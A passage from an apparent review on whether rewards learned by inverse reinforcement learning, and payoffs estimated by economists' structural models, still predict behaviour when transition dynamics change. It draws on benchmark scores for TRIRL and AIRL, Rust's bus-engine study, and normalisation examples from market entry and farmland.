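The paper's own method, TRIRL, is meant to pass this check. GAIL and AIRL update the policy only slightly in each round, so the policy is not optimal for the current reward. TRIRL also makes small policy updates, but it then scales back the change to the reward until the new policy is optimal for the resulting reward. In theory, a new agent could therefore recover the learned behaviour by optimising the final reward. The transfer tests used a version of TRIRL whose reward is linear in learned features.

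The table gives normalised scores, where 1 is roughly the demonstrator's level in the original task. "Learning" is the policy's score when the method finished learning the reward.

| Task and change | TRIRL: learning | TRIRL: retrained, original | TRIRL: retrained, changed | AIRL: learning | AIRL: retrained, original | AIRL: retrained, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, flipped | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
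| Ant, front legs disabled | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Half-Cheetah, headwind | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Half-Cheetah, Martian gravity | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.08 | −0.10 |

AIRL's reward failed even on the unchanged ant, where the score fell from 0.59 to 0.10 when a new agent was trained on the frozen reward. AIRL also did far worse in the flipped maze than in Fu and colleagues' version of the test, and its results varied widely between runs. Diwan and colleagues found that only a fraction of the runs reached a meaningful score. They suggest that AIRL's reward may help only a learner whose policy is already similar to the one the reward was trained with.

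TRIRL's results are much better, but they do not fully isolate the effect of the dynamics. On Half-Cheetah, its score fell from 0.70 to 0.30 under Martian gravity. The learned reward may be inaccurate for behaviour that matters only in low gravity, the robot may be unable to run as well there, or training may be harder. Training an agent on the true reward under Martian gravity would help distinguish these explanations. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like earlier ones, cannot by itself distinguish rewards that lead to the same behaviour in the original environment.

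A frozen GAIL reward can also work better than theory predicts. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) trained new agents to steer simulated ships towards destinations that the learned rewards had not covered. Agents trained with GAIL's frozen classifier reached the goal in 62% of attempts, about the same as with one version of AIRL (59%) and far more often than with random actions (9%). The original AIRL, which uses a state-only reward, did best at 81%. A real classifier evidently stops short of the theoretical optimum, where it would output 0.5 everywhere, so it can still contain a usable signal. But these tests changed the destinations and not the dynamics, so they do not show that GAIL's signal would still be useful if the ships responded differently to steering.

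### Telling the explanations apart

For the disabled ant, researchers could compare how much learned reward the policies that scored 316 and 130 each earn. This would help show whether the learned reward is wrong or the training was poor. If the policy that scored 316 earns more, the training algorithm failed to find a policy that the learned reward favours, and better training might help. If it earns less, the learned reward ranks the two policies in the wrong order, and better training on that reward could not be relied on to help.

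The same idea works for imitation, with distance from the demonstrator's states in place of the learned reward. On the dense Half-Cheetah, GAIL-S scored 923 and I2L scored 3,975. If the GAIL-S policy visits states closer to the demonstrator's, then matching those states is a misleading target, because a closer match earns less. If the I2L policy is closer, GAIL-S failed to find the better match. Gangwani and Peng also trained agents on the true reward in each changed environment, but used those agents only to check the inequality behind I2L.

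## Evidence from human and business decisions

Records of real decisions can show whether people behave as the models assume. But researchers who don't know the true reward can only compare predicted behaviour with what people do. This comparison tests transfer only if circumstances changed between the recorded decisions and the predicted ones.

Economists call the problem of changed circumstances the Lucas critique. In a 1976 passage that Cao and colleagues quote, Robert Lucas wrote that people's decision rules "vary systematically with changes in the structure of series relevant to the decision ...". The series are quantities that change over time, such as prices and incomes, so a change in their structure is a change in the transition dynamics.

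*Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models* (Norets and Tang, 2014) uses job search to distinguish two kinds of policy change. A higher unemployment benefit changes the payoff from staying out of work, while a longer-lasting one changes the transitions. An equation that describes how often jobseekers accepted offers under the old rules predicts the same acceptance rate under the new ones, so using it amounts to policy reuse.

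Structural estimation is the economists' version of re-planning. The researcher estimates people's payoffs and the transition probabilities, changes whatever a proposed policy would change, and solves the decision problem again.

### Replacing bus engines

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, applied this method to the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month he could keep a bus's engine or replace it. The state is the mileage since the last replacement, in steps of 5,000 miles. Running costs, which include the goodwill lost when a bus breaks down, rise with mileage. A replacement has a fixed cost and returns the mileage to zero. Rust used 8,156 monthly observations on 104 buses, made from 1974 to 1985.

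The model also gives each option a random cost or benefit that Zurcher could see but Rust could not. Under the distribution Rust assumed for these terms, the choice probabilities follow the same softmax rule as those of an entropy-regularised demonstrator with λ = 1. Zurcher always takes the best action in this model, and his choices look random only because Rust could not see these terms.

The choices reveal costs only relative to the size of these random factors. Rust converted them into dollars using the company's actual replacement costs.

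| | 1975 buses | Newer buses |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of replacing an engine | $7,513 | $9,499 |
| Average mileage at replacement | 257,336 | 199,733 |
| Estimated rise in monthly running costs per 5,000 miles | $1.70 | $3.75 |

Zurcher replaced the newer engines sooner even though they cost about 25% more. According to the estimates, he did so because their running costs seemed to him to rise more than twice as fast as those of the older engines.

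Rust wanted to predict how many engines the company would replace each year at prices it had never paid. Engine prices had barely changed, so he could not tell from past purchases alone how demand would respond. At the actual parts price of $4,343, a version of the model in which Zurcher considered only the current month's costs predicted the same demand as the forward-looking version. It predicted more replacements than the forward-looking version at lower prices and fewer at higher prices.

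For the 1975 buses, on which this prediction was based, the data only narrowly favoured the forward-looking version (p = 0.053). Rust also asked Zurcher, who made the replacement decisions, and he said that the forward-looking version's curves best described his practice. In those curves, the chance of replacement levels off at 7% or 8% a month after 350,000 miles, whereas in the short-sighted version it exceeds 20% at 450,000 miles.

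Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, replicated Rust's twelve estimates and six tests for short-sightedness, and found that discrepancies in data processing changed the estimates only modestly. Rust's model also assumes that the unseen factors in one month are unrelated to those in the next. A test rejected this assumption for the newer buses (p = 0.004) but not for the 1975 ones. Norets and Tang found that the payoffs in the model depend heavily on the assumed distribution of these factors. Without an assumed distribution, payoff parameters five times as large as those that generated the data would fit equally well. The predicted choices after a policy change varied much less at most mileages.

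Rust had no data from a period with different engine prices, so the study does not test its own demand curve.

### Setting one payoff to zero

Rust could recover the costs only because he assumed that replacing an engine costs the same at any mileage. Without such restrictions, choices leave one number per state undetermined, as with the free value function. Economists often remove this freedom by setting the payoff of one action to zero. *Identification and counterfactuals in dynamic models of market entry and exit* (Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, 2014) explains that the data in these models do not separately identify the entry cost, the fixed operating cost and the scrap value a firm receives when it leaves the market. Researchers usually set the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero because data on them are rare.

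*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows the consequences in a simulated example with a discount factor of 0.95. The firm's true scrap value is 10, its entry cost is 9 and its fixed cost is 5.5.

| Payoff | True | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the market | −9 | 0.5 | −113.5 |
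| Leaving the market | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Staying in when demand is high | 8 | 7.5 | 13.5 |

All three columns lead to the same choices because they differ only by potential shaping. The second column can be obtained from the first by setting Φ to 10 for a firm already in the market and 0 for any other firm. This raises the payoff from entering by 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, and lowers the payoff from leaving by 10 and from staying by 0.5. The third column uses Φ = −110, since the payoff from staying must rise by 5.5 and each unit of Φ changes it by only 0.05. An error of 5.5 in the fixed cost therefore leads to an error of 104.5 in the entry cost.

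Suppose a regulator starts approving only half of all entry applications, at random, and firms pay the entry cost either way. The shaping then no longer cancels. The model with the scrap value set to zero gives entering a false bonus of 0.95 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.75, while the model with the fixed cost set to zero gives it a false penalty of 52.25, even though both fit the old data equally well.

A change in how demand fluctuates does no harm here because Φ depends only on whether the firm is in the market. When Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulated such a change, all three versions of the model predicted that the chance of entering when demand is low would rise from 73% to 87%.

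They also state the general condition. Let T(a) be the matrix of transition probabilities for action a, and let a₀ be the action whose payoffs the researcher fixes. If only the dynamics change, the predicted behaviour is the same for every choice of those payoffs exactly when the matrix

(I − γT(a))(I − γT(a₀))⁻¹

is the same before and after the change for every action a. This matrix shows how the other payoffs must adjust to keep behaviour the same when the researcher alters the fixed ones. If the matrix changes, the old adjustment no longer works.

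Few changes in dynamics meet the condition. Kalouptsidi and colleagues credit this result to Aguirregabiria and Suzuki and to Norets and Tang. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki tried a change of this kind in a model of entry and exit, and the predicted response went in the wrong direction. Most applied studies of changing dynamics avoid the problem by assuming a formula for how market conditions affect profits. The data can then identify the part of the payoff that matters, if the formula is right.

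Predictions about changed payoffs can fail too. In the simulated example, all three versions predict that a subsidy of 0.9 for each entry raises the chance of entering when demand is low from 73% to 80%. A subsidy of 10% of the entry cost is worth the same 0.9 to the real firm, but the versions' predictions now differ. With the scrap value set to zero, the estimated entry cost is negative, so cutting it by 10% makes entry less attractive and the predicted chance falls slightly. With the fixed cost set to zero, the subsidy is worth 11.35 and the predicted chance is 99.8%.

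### A fertiliser tax on American farmland

Kalouptsidi and colleagues found a similar reversal in real data on whether American farmers planted crops. Their sample covers 515 counties from 2010 to 2013, and earlier years for some of them. The state includes the number of years since a field last grew crops. One version of the model sets the cost of not planting to zero. The other estimates this cost from the resale prices of farmland, assuming that a field's price equals its value to the owner.

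| Average estimated cost per acre | Cost of not planting set to zero | Using land prices |
|---|---|---|
| Planting straight after crops | $722 | $1,229 |
| Planting after one year without crops | $2,584 | $1,119 |
| Planting after two or more years without crops | $5,071 | $4,530 |
| Not planting, straight after crops | $0 | $2,380 |

Both versions predict the same response to a lasting 10% rise in crop returns, with a long-run elasticity of 0.57. The data identify how farmers respond to returns, so this prediction does not depend on the assumption about not planting.

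It does matter for a fertiliser tax. Soil recovers nutrients when a field rests, so a farmer who plants after a year's rest may need less fertiliser. Kalouptsidi and colleagues modelled the tax as an extra cost of planting without a rest, equal to a tenth of what a rest would save. In the first version, planting after a rest costs $1,862 more on average than planting without one, so the saving is negative, the tax acts as a subsidy, and cropland rises by 32%. In the version with land prices, a rest saves about $110 on average, and cropland falls by 16%.

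The land-price version is more plausible, and a statistical test rejected the assumption that not planting costs nothing. But the estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for planting after one year's rest of $284 to $4,020 per acre, and nobody observed farmers under such a tax. The example shows that assuming a zero cost for convenience can reverse a prediction about real decisions. It does not measure how well a reward transfers to new dynamics, because only the payoffs change and a field's history evolves as before.

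### Comparing groups and reporting ranges

In 2014, Norets and Tang proposed a remedy that resembles the later results on demonstrations from several environments. If two groups of people have the same payoffs but face different transition probabilities, their choices together can identify the payoffs. They suggested applying this to retirement decisions, because incomes evolve differently for different workers. But people who chose different careers may also value income and leisure differently, which would violate the assumption of equal payoffs, and a researcher could mistake that difference for an effect of the dynamics.

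Without suitable groups, a researcher can report the full range of predictions that fit the data. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, compute such ranges under mild assumptions, such as positive entry costs. They then re-examine a 2007 study of export subsidies, which had found that subsidising export revenue gave the highest net return and subsidising the cost of starting to export the lowest.

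That ranking holds under weaker assumptions, but only if the scrap value is the same in all circumstances. If it can vary, subsidies for starting to export might be the best of the three types. Judging by prices for new and demolished ships, scrap values in shipping change dramatically with market conditions.

### Predictions checked against behaviour

In the taxi study by Ziebart and colleagues, the predicted routes for trips the learner had not seen shared about 79% of their distance with the drivers' actual routes, compared with about 72% for the quickest route. This shows that the learned weights captured something about the drivers' preferences. But the new trips used the same road network, so weights with errors that data from that network could not reveal could have predicted the routes just as well.

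Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to highway driving, Twitter use and water releases from Lake Como in Italy (*Dealing with multiple experts and non-stationarity in inverse reinforcement learning*, 2021). They grouped people with similar estimated reward weights, and divided the lake's records into periods in which the operator seemed to have different priorities. They used the weights to interpret behaviour and did not measure how well they transferred to new dynamics.

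The work of Likmeta and colleagues also shows why data from several people or periods may not help with transfer. The theory requires the same weights under different dynamics, but they looked for differences in the weights. If a dam operator releases more water in one decade than in another, the operator's priorities may have changed, or the rainfall, or both. A learner that wrongly assumes constant priorities will attribute the whole change to the dynamics and infer the wrong weights.

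*Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Todd and Wolpin, 2006) provides a stronger test. The Mexican government paid poor families whose children attended school, and randomly assigned villages to receive the payments immediately or later. Todd and Wolpin modelled how parents decide about schooling and having children. They estimated the model without data on families already receiving the subsidy, then predicted how the subsidy would affect attendance. The predictions broadly matched the effects found in the experiment.

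Children's wages varied in the data, so the model could predict the effect of a school attendance subsidy that no family had received. A child who attends school gives up a wage, so the subsidy affects the family's choice much as a lower wage would.

This is good evidence that a model of real people's payoffs can predict behaviour under a new policy. However, the policy changed the payoffs but not the transitions. It added a known amount of money to one action, and Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that the response to such an addition does not depend on which payoff the researcher sets to zero. The experiment therefore could not reveal the errors that arise when the dynamics change. A comparable test for dynamics could fit a model to jobseekers' choices before a government extends unemployment benefits to cover more weeks, then compare the model's predictions with jobseekers' choices afterwards.
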